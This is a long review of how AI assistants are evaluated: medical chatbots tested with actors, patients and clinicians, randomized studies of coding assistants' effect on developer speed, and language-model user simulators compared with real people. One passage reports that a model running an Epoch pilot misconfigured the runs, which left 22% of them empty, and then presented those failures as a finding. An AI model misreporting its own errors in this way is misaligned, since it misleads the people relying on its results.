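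Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and what emotions they showed. The researchers then built simulated patients with five personas and used them to test four models, with clinicians grading 1,164 cases. The way a patient communicated could significantly change the urgency a model assigned to the case. Standardized patients are trained to remove this kind of variation. Evaluators could restore some of it by having different actors present the same facts tersely, anxiously or with many digressions.

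### Who should judge the conversation

In Boston, doctors rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including whether it showed empathy. Two later studies also found that clinicians and users judge different things. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two tools for deciding how urgently patients need care. Clinicians' and other people's ratings of the conversations hardly agreed, with correlations of 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none).

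*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The assistant made participants feel better prepared, but their ratings of its helpfulness were unrelated to clinicians' ratings of its quality. Evaluators who ask only one of these groups may therefore choose an assistant that the other would rate poorly. Neither group's ratings measure health outcomes, and the researchers leave the assistant's effect on those outcomes and on real appointments to future work.

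### When the user is a clinician

Some medical AI assistants advise clinicians and never talk to patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and marks possible errors green, yellow or red by severity. *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

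The tool was used with real patients on ordinary working days, and it worked well only after Penda actively encouraged clinicians to heed its warnings. An acted test could easily miss the need for that encouragement. Another clinic using the same software without it might see a much smaller benefit.

The evidence that the tool improved patients' health is weaker. The reviewers judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could seem to prevent more errors than it does. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients usually recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician writes, so detecting even a useful tool's effect on their health might take a larger or longer trial.

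In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant inside one American hospital's records system. Staff used it 74,729 times between September 2025 and April 2026, but gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only 1.6% of the time. The researchers trained a simple program on the earlier ratings and used it to predict which answers users would reject over the next 4.5 months.

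The program's score was how often it would give a higher risk to a rejected query than to an accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.618 with only the text of the query, and 0.719 when it also had the user's job and department and the name of the model. In cardiology, doctors rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One doctor complained that a summary left out a patient's pacemaker.

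The cardiology figures are rough because a few people may have supplied many of these ratings. They still show a problem with treating "clinicians" as interchangeable when recruiting for a scripted test. If evaluators asked ten nurse practitioners to try the assistant on an invented patient, the evaluators might report that nearly everyone was satisfied, then find that the cardiologists refuse to use it. They could also easily overlook busy trainee doctors, who used the hospital's assistant often but seldom rated it.

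### Emotional conversations, assigned and chosen

People also bring loneliness, grief and quarrels to general assistants. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how this affects them. One was a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

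The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked at ordinary use. Phang and colleagues used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

Both studies found that the heaviest users reported more signs of depending on ChatGPT, but neither can establish whether heavy use causes dependence. The trial assigned topics and voices at random while letting participants choose how much to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may make people dependent, or people who are already lonely and inclined to become dependent may use ChatGPT more.

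The trial gives stronger evidence about topics because the researchers assigned them. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with greater dependence. Both dependence results are the opposite of what we would expect if personal conversations created dependence.

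Assigning the topic may have changed the effect. People in the personal group received a prompt each day, whether or not anything was troubling them. In real use, someone might choose to talk to ChatGPT about a break-up late at night, soon after it happens. A person who would never have started such a conversation might find it gloomy and not want to return, which would increase loneliness and reduce dependence. People who seek out these conversations might react differently.

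An invented example shows how the average could mislead. Suppose 15% of participants would choose personal conversations, and that these conversations raise their dependence by 4 points on some scale but lower everyone else's by 1 point:

average effect = 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25

The trial would show a slight reduction in dependence, even though the people who choose to have such conversations become more dependent. Data from ordinary use show what happens to those people, but researchers can't use the data to separate the effects of a conversation from people's reasons for starting it.

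Researchers could deal with both problems by asking everyone which topics they would choose before assigning topics at random. Among people who would choose personal topics, they could then compare those who were assigned them with those who were assigned something else. This would take a much larger trial. If 15% of people would choose personal topics, then with 981 people divided among three kinds of topic, only about 50 would both choose personal topics and be assigned them.

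### Emergencies and the ethical limit

The Boston study left out emergencies, so it did not test whether AMIE recognises them in real patients. Evaluators still depend mainly on scripted cases for situations where a mistake could be fatal.

In one such test, researchers gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, 60 scenarios in 16 variations each, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, and compared its answers with those of three doctors (Advisory Board, 2026). According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergencies. It was right about only 35.2% of non-urgent cases, often suggesting care that people didn't need.

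This is a serious fault, and the researchers found it without endangering anyone. But the test can't show how many people with emergencies would be harmed. The 16 variations were meant to produce the same answer, so the 960 replies cover only 60 medical problems. No patient wrote any of the messages. Real people might leave out the alarming symptom and get even worse advice, or they might ignore the assistant and call an ambulance.

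A silent test could bring evaluators somewhat closer to real emergencies. Emergency department patients who are stable and already receiving care could type what they would have asked at home. Neither they nor the staff would see the assistant's reply, and researchers would later compare it with the diagnosis. This would test the assistant on real symptoms in patients' own words. But a nurse would have asked the patients several questions before they typed anything, so they might mention details they would have left out at home. The test also couldn't show whether anyone would follow the advice.

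Researchers can study even people in distress if staff supervise the conversations and can reach patients in time. Brodeur and colleagues describe a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which staff monitored every reply and contacted patients if a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in immediate danger.

### From acted cases to open use

Evaluators can move towards real use in stages, increasing the number of patients and reducing the supervision as evidence accumulates.

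| Stage | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts without participants | ChatGPT Health's 60 scenarios | Whether the assistant fails when it has the relevant facts | What people would tell it, and whether they would follow its advice |
| Acted consultations | AMIE with standardized patients | How assistants and doctors compare on identical cases, including dangerous ones | Real symptoms, motives and mistrust |
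| Closely supervised patients | AMIE in Boston | Whether patients can use it, and how often a doctor needs to step in | Rare harms, excluded patients and what happens without a supervisor |
| A controlled trial in ordinary care | AI Consult at Penda Health | Whether care improves compared with usual practice | Other clinics, and effects too small or slow for the trial to detect |
| Open use with monitoring | A hospital's query logs | Who uses it, for what, and which new problems appear | What would have happened without it |

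The number of patients limits what each stage can show about safety. To be 95% confident that an assistant causes serious harm in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 conversations without any serious harm. The Boston study would have to be 30 times as large to reach that number, and a doctor would have to watch every chat.

Supervision can be relaxed gradually. At the health company Alan, a doctor has to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur and colleagues. That takes less staff time than watching every conversation live, but a patient could act on a bad reply before the doctor sees it, so this approach suits questions about a mild rash better than questions about chest pain. Later, doctors might review only a random sample of conversations, plus any that mention dangerous symptoms. The random sample is important because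 a filter for "chest pain" won't catch someone who writes "feels like an elephant sitting on me".

Actors remain useful after an assistant is released. If doctors find that it missed a heart attack because of how the patient described the symptoms, evaluators can have actors repeat the patient's words to test the next version before patients use it.

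## Work: from set exercises to people's own jobs

Medical researchers start with actors because a bad answer could injure a patient, but a bad suggestion to a programmer is rarely dangerous, so companies could test coding assistants on their own staff within months after the first ones went on sale. Researchers have since measured how these assistants affect programmers' speed in a set exercise, in company offices and on people's own projects. Programmers using them took anywhere from less than half the usual time to about a fifth longer than usual.

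### One exercise and a pay scale

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers through the website Upwork and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request and returned a file or an error code. It didn't have to handle real network traffic. They timed each participant until the program passed twelve automatic tests, which participants could read in advance.

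Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

The exercise suited the tool because participants didn't have to understand a large existing program or get a colleague to approve their code. They also had a financial reason to accept any suggestion that passed the tests, since they earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code.

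Participants also knew what the study was about, because the task file welcomed them to "the GitHub Copilot study". Afterwards, those who had used Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by an average of 35%. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average when asked how much it would have helped. This resembles Orne's check with people who never do the task, and it suggests that the estimates reflected expectation as much as experience, so the measured times are better evidence.

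### Random access at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023, then left them to their normal work. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, usually reviewed by a colleague) that each developer completed per week.

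Across three trials, developers who used Copilot completed 26.1% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. A fourth trial, also at Accenture, was abandoned when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%.

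At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with access to the tool signed up in the first two weeks, and across the companies around 30–40% never tried it. The researchers therefore had to estimate the effect on users from the difference between developers with and without access. Suppose developers with access complete 10% more pull requests than those without, and half of them use the tool. If access does nothing for the other half, users must be completing 20% more. A company that bought licences for everyone would still get only a 10% increase overall if half its developers didn't use the tool.

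Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each, compared with 56% less in Peng's exercise. The two results could both be right if Copilot sped up the writing of code equally in both places but the exercise left out the other parts of the job. If writing code takes 37% of the time a task needs, and discussion, testing and review take the rest, cutting the writing time by 56% shortens the whole task by 21%.

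### Sixteen developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let programmers bring their own tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who maintain well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years.

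Each developer listed real bugs and features and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no reason to rush. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

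Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five had contributed to the slowdown. Many of these were specific to the setting, where experts work on large projects with high standards, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI is useless in other settings. They also criticise the earlier research, arguing that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data. They object to counting pull requests because a developer with AI might split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues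 answer that habits within a company keep the size of a pull request fairly stable.

### The same design, half a year later

METR began a second round in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task themselves. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

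In the follow-up, the estimate for the original group moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR describes the new result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly states that the estimate was essentially unchanged.

METR calls the new figures "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speed-up. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the study was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

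### The people and tasks that go missing

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI. Those who decline to join the study are likely to be the most enthusiastic users. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This had already happened in the first study. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks, along with large open-ended ones that were hard to describe in advance.

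Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three, so it saves 31% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving will be 10%. That figure is correct for the tasks in the study, since they were still randomly assigned to allow AI or not, but it badly understates how much time AI saves this developer.

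Tasks that developers abandon after the coin flip cause a worse problem, because the two groups are then no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours without AI and half take ten, and AI saves 20% on both. The averages should be 6 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the average without AI falls to about 4.7 hours, and AI appears to slow people down slightly. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take, as METR did in 2025, would correct some of this bias, but not if people abandon the tasks that turn out harder than they expected.

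*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the missing people and tasks. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, which it does not present as a best guess. Nobody can check this estimate against the missing tasks, because the data do not include them.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but probably drive more people away. Or it could forbid AI on one task in ten instead of one in two. Developers would then have less reason to withhold tasks, but the study would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision.

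These difficulties will grow as assistants improve. Microsoft had to end its trial early in 2023 because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too. By early 2026, one of METR's participants compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. For people this used to AI, working without it has become artificial, even when the task is their own.

### Everything changes at once

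| Study | Participants | Who chose the tasks | Familiarity with the code | Outcome | Tools | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | The researchers, who set one exercise | None | Time to pass twelve tests | Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their ordinary jobs | Their employer's code | Pull requests per week | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26.1% more (about 6% to 46% more) |
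| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | The developers | About five years on the project | Reported time per task | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, returning developers | 10 of the same 16 | The developers | Their own projects | Reported time per task | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
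| METR, new developers | 47 open-source developers | The developers | Their own projects, some smaller and newer | Reported time per task | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

In the first three rows, the benefit of AI seems to shrink and then reverse as the work becomes more natural, but any of several other differences between the studies could explain part of this trend. The participants also become more expert and know the code better, the tools are newer, and the outcome changes from time to a count of finished work and back to time. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, which would make AI look better in Peng's study and worse in METR's.

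METR's results are the best reason not to attribute the trend to scripting. Both of its rounds used real tasks that developers had chosen from their own projects, yet the estimate for the returning developers moved by 37 percentage points. Better tools are the most likely cause, although the pay had also changed and only ten of the 16 developers came back. If results can change that much between two studies of real work, the gap between Peng's exercise and METR's first trial can't be attributed to the use of a set exercise.

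### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To isolate that effect, researchers would need the same developers, tools, months, pay and way of measuring time throughout, and would change only the task. Each developer could do three kinds of work:

1. Tasks they chose themselves, in their own project.
2. Tasks the researchers wrote for that project, with a similar expected length.
3. Tasks the researchers wrote for a project the developer has never seen.

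Researchers would randomly assign whether AI was allowed on each task. Comparing AI's effect on the first and second kinds of task would show what changes when someone else sets the task, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of familiarity. Researchers could add Peng's web server task as a fourth kind to see what happens when the task is also small and self-contained.

A study like this could be fairly small only if scripting had a huge effect. METR's 2025 interval gives a rough idea of how much programming times vary. Based on that variation, a study with 246 tasks of each kind would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 27% of time saved on set tasks and none on people's own. Detecting a difference about half as large would take roughly four times as many tasks. Every developer would also have to work without AI some of the time, so the study would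 have the same recruitment problem as METR's.

### More code, and more to review

Newer workplace evidence comes mostly from output records, which are plentiful but lack a control group. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the total effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

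More code can also mean more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. If an assistant saves a developer one hour but adds 40 minutes to the reviewer's work, the team gains 20 minutes. Peng's exercise had no reviewer, and METR's trials counted the time developers spent responding to reviews but not the time reviewers spent reading the code.

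Asking people is cheaper. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. The two can differ, since a programmer might use AI to build a dashboard ten times faster than by hand, but would never have spent the time to build it without AI. METR warns that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Developers in its own earlier study believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, whereas participants in Peng's study underestimated how much Copilot had helped them. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no standard correction could fix both.

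### Consultants and customer support

Cui and colleagues summarise a set exercise and a workplace study, both on office work. In the exercise, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did 18 tasks researchers had designed to resemble their daily work, and AI raised their productivity by 12–25%. In the workplace study, customer-support agents became 14% more productive when their employer introduced an assistant that helped them in chats with customers.

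The workplace figure falls within the range from the exercise, whereas Peng's and METR's results were far apart. This may be because a support agent's day already consists of short, separate problems, much like exercises, while a programmer may need years of background to change one line safely. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because consulting and customer support are different jobs and the support company introduced its assistant in stages instead of assigning it at random. A firmer test would have the same support agents handle both invented customers and their usual live chats in the same week, with and without the assistant, and compare the gains.

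### Realistic tasks with nobody helping

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer could have learned from the index that these were the strongest models, but not that their work would fall short of Epoch's standard.

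*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the scores from an earlier round, published in October, in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Their output met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece at that level. Such work can still be helpful, but a person has to check it and fix each mistake. The missing points may be the hardest ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

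The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping such tasks makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but a result of "none" then describes only the tasks that remain. METR's developers had withheld tasks because AI was too useful on them, so both sets of results leave out the most successful uses of AI.

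Epoch's tasks are more realistic than a toy web server, but its study doesn't measure what METR's did, because no user was involved. An employee working with GPT-6 Astra might have noticed the empty answers after ten minutes and told it to start again. The scores therefore can't show whether an assistant would save Epoch's staff time, or how much. If a report takes an employee four hours to write alone, a draft that meets 65% of the standard might save an hour and a half, after 15 minutes on instructions, 45 on checking and 90 on repairs. But if the faults are hard to find in the analysis, checking and repairs could take five hours, which is longer than writing the report alone.

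## When a language model plays the user

Epoch's test had no user. Evaluators who want one but can't recruit a person for every test now often have a language model play the part. They give this user simulator the same kind of scenario and persona they write for people like Dana. Developers also use simulators to train assistants. In 2026, several research teams compared simulators with people and found differences large enough to change a test's result.

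### What goes into a simulator

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tests how well an assistant serves the customers of a shop, an airline or a telecoms company while following the company's rules. In one shop task, which *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reprints, the simulator plays a customer named Yusuf Hernandez.

| Part of the scenario | Yusuf's task |
|---|---|
| Persona | "You are shy, rigid" |
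| Goal | Exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zipper, and make his Washington address the default |
| Known facts | His name and email address. He doesn't want to reveal the Washington address, but it is in one of his orders |
| Unknown facts | None (in other tasks, the customer may have forgotten an email address) |

The simulator reads this text and writes Yusuf's first message. The assistant, which can't see the scenario, replies. The simulator then reads the scenario again, along with the conversation so far, and writes the next message. A stopping rule ends the exchange. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), for example, the conversation ends when the simulator writes an agreed signal or when it reaches a maximum length.

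According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), software then scores the assistant by checking whether the company's database ended up in exactly the right state and whether the assistant gave the customer all the essential information. Yusuf's assistant would fail if it exchanged the jacket but forgot the address.

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer has tools of its own, and the assistant has to guide the customer in using them. Barres and Dong found that assistants did significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone, so a test without a simulated user would overstate their ability.

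### The same assistant with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the user in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Three people did each of the 165 shop and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations, and 31 language models played the user in the same tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' poor grasp of the instructions rather than to realism.

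The people playing customers often disagreed with the automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successful to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both judgments are incomplete, because the customer can't see whether the assistant changed the wrong order and the database doesn't record how many times the customer had to ask.

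Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each of them four tasks from a pool of 18. The researchers had first run the shop tasks five times each with a simulator, then chosen three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. With the American participants it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the average hides errors in opposite directions. The researchers measured these with a calibration error:

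calibration error = sum over the levels of (share of human conversations at that level) × |success with people − success with simulators|

For the Americans, this was 15.1 points. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time.

Rerunning the same simulator would probably have produced some of the first gap. An assistant that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were merely hard. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on three tasks.

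The choice of simulator also affects the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same assistant scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulator between two releases could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in its assistant.

### Too wordy and too well informed

In one of Zhou's tasks, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

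*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 logged conversations on 16 subjects and found a similar pattern. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that worked from written instructions averaged between 309 and 2,102, while the one trained on real users' messages averaged 90. Simulators also revealed more about their invented lives and gave much more positive feedback than real users did. Simulators don't always write more than people, though. Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulated and human customers wrote messages of similar length.

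The simulated user's tendency to volunteer information probably matters more than length. As with Dana's photo, an assistant that never asks for an order number does no worse in the test if the simulated customer always supplies it.

### Do simulators get annoyed?

People are often curt with a bad assistant. To test whether simulators also react to bad service, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built two shopping assistants at Google for *ConvApparel*. The good one was helpful and searched the catalogue properly. The bad one subtly misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant details and used a weakened search. The researchers asked 897 paid participants to look for clothes as if shopping for themselves, and sent about one task in five to the bad assistant without telling them. After each of the 4,146 conversations, participants reread it and rated how they had felt at every turn. They reported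 more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

Three kinds of simulator then had 300 conversations with each assistant. In *ConvApparel*, a blog post about the research, Meshi and Goldman (2026) say that the simulator with only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two learned from the human conversations, either by reading similar ones as examples or through further training. Even when they had learned only from conversations with the good assistant, they showed more frustration with the bad one and accepted fewer of its recommendations.

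This is encouraging, but another language model judged the simulators' frustration from their messages. When the same model judged people's messages, its ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with the frustration those people reported. Human onlookers did no better. So the experiment shows that a simulator can learn to write like an annoyed customer, but it may not give up when a customer would. The participants also knew the assistant was a prototype that might work badly, which could have made them more forgiving than ordinary shoppers.

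### Pushing back for a different reason

Even a simulator that objects as often as people do can object to different things. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Simulators read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one.

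| Share of replies that push back | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Real users objected mostly when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas Luna objected mostly when the assistant was wrong. Luna pushed back after 16.2% of the endorsements that a judging model considered correct and 58.1% of those it considered incorrect. Real users pushed back after 7.2% and 12.2%, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna corrected the physics, arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold.

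Developers who use such a simulator to test for sycophancy would learn much more about how the assistant responds to a well-informed critic than about whether it gives in to someone who is confident and mistaken.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to real users because they pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, but they pushed back far too often, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. A language model labelled all the replies, and the result for Luna weakens if some of its "I meant ..." messages count as pushback. Even so, the Claude simulators were more argumentative than real users, whereas Zhou's customer-service simulators were too accommodating. Making every simulator ruder to correct the accommodating ones could therefore make others less realistic.

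### Too much alike

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and writing. They had a language model describe each user's behavior, such as how they made requests, gave context and responded. They then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and measured the difference between how real and simulated users were spread across them, with zero meaning an identical spread. Two sets of real users doing similar coding tasks differed by 0.028, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411, although the best simulator had been trained on WildChat. Most simulators behaved similarly. Combining two that behaved differently came closer to real users than either did alone.

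Bean's simulated patients had the same fault, with results that hardly varied between attempts. Uniformity can also hide which users an assistant serves badly. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a developer relying on the simulator would have been most misled about the people the assistant served worst.

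Asking a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably work. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* replaced hand-written instructions with an automated search. A program wrote varied personas, then repeatedly tested and revised them to bring the simulated conversations closer to human ones. Sixteen people then read 87 conversations without knowing who had written the customer's messages. They judged the improved simulator to be human 80.4% of the time, the ordinary one 46.5%, and actual humans 80.0%.

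### When the people have a script too

For the shop and airline tasks, the human conversations that guided this search came from Zhou's 451 participants, who were playing customers and didn't have the problems they described, such as a broken air purifier. A simulator that imitates them perfectly therefore behaves like people following a script.

The problem is easiest to see as a sum:

simulator − real users = (simulator − scripted people) + (scripted people − real users)

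Suppose an assistant succeeds with 75% of simulated customers, 65% of people playing customers and 50% of real customers. Measured against the people playing customers, the simulator's error is 10 points. If developers improve the simulator until it also gives 65%, the measured error will fall to zero, but the simulator will still overestimate real success by 15 points.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need. Their quality check may have widened the difference. A language model scored each participant on how well they had played the character and followed the instructions, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. This removes people who weren't trying, but it could also remove some who behaved like real impatient customers.

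A real customer may misunderstand the assistant, but a person given a script can also fail by not following it fully. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators, partly because people had followed their instructions incompletely. The ConvApparel participants could follow their own taste, but they weren't going to receive the clothes. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) collected a second version of the ConvApparel data, again by asking paid participants to pretend.

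Some simulator tasks are so tightly scripted that people can't reasonably act them out. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* had to rewrite 30 τ²-bench tasks for a live test of two assistants. The new versions left out the prescribed temperament (such as an instruction to be "a mysterious person"), repeated statements of the same goal, the intended solution, and any values that the customer was supposed to get from the assistant. Participants started with a short briefing that listed numbered goals, and details such as a postcode appeared on cards only when the assistant asked for them.

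This probably made the conversations more natural, but it replaced one script with another. Each set of cards offered a cooperative response and a resistant one, such as doubting the assistant or withholding something. Participants used their own words and could ignore the cards, but the researchers had suggested some of the resistance in their conversations.

The test involved 36 people and 239 conversations. An assistant trained partly on the more varied simulated customers succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on the ordinary simulator. The 23% improvement reported in the abstract is relative. The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

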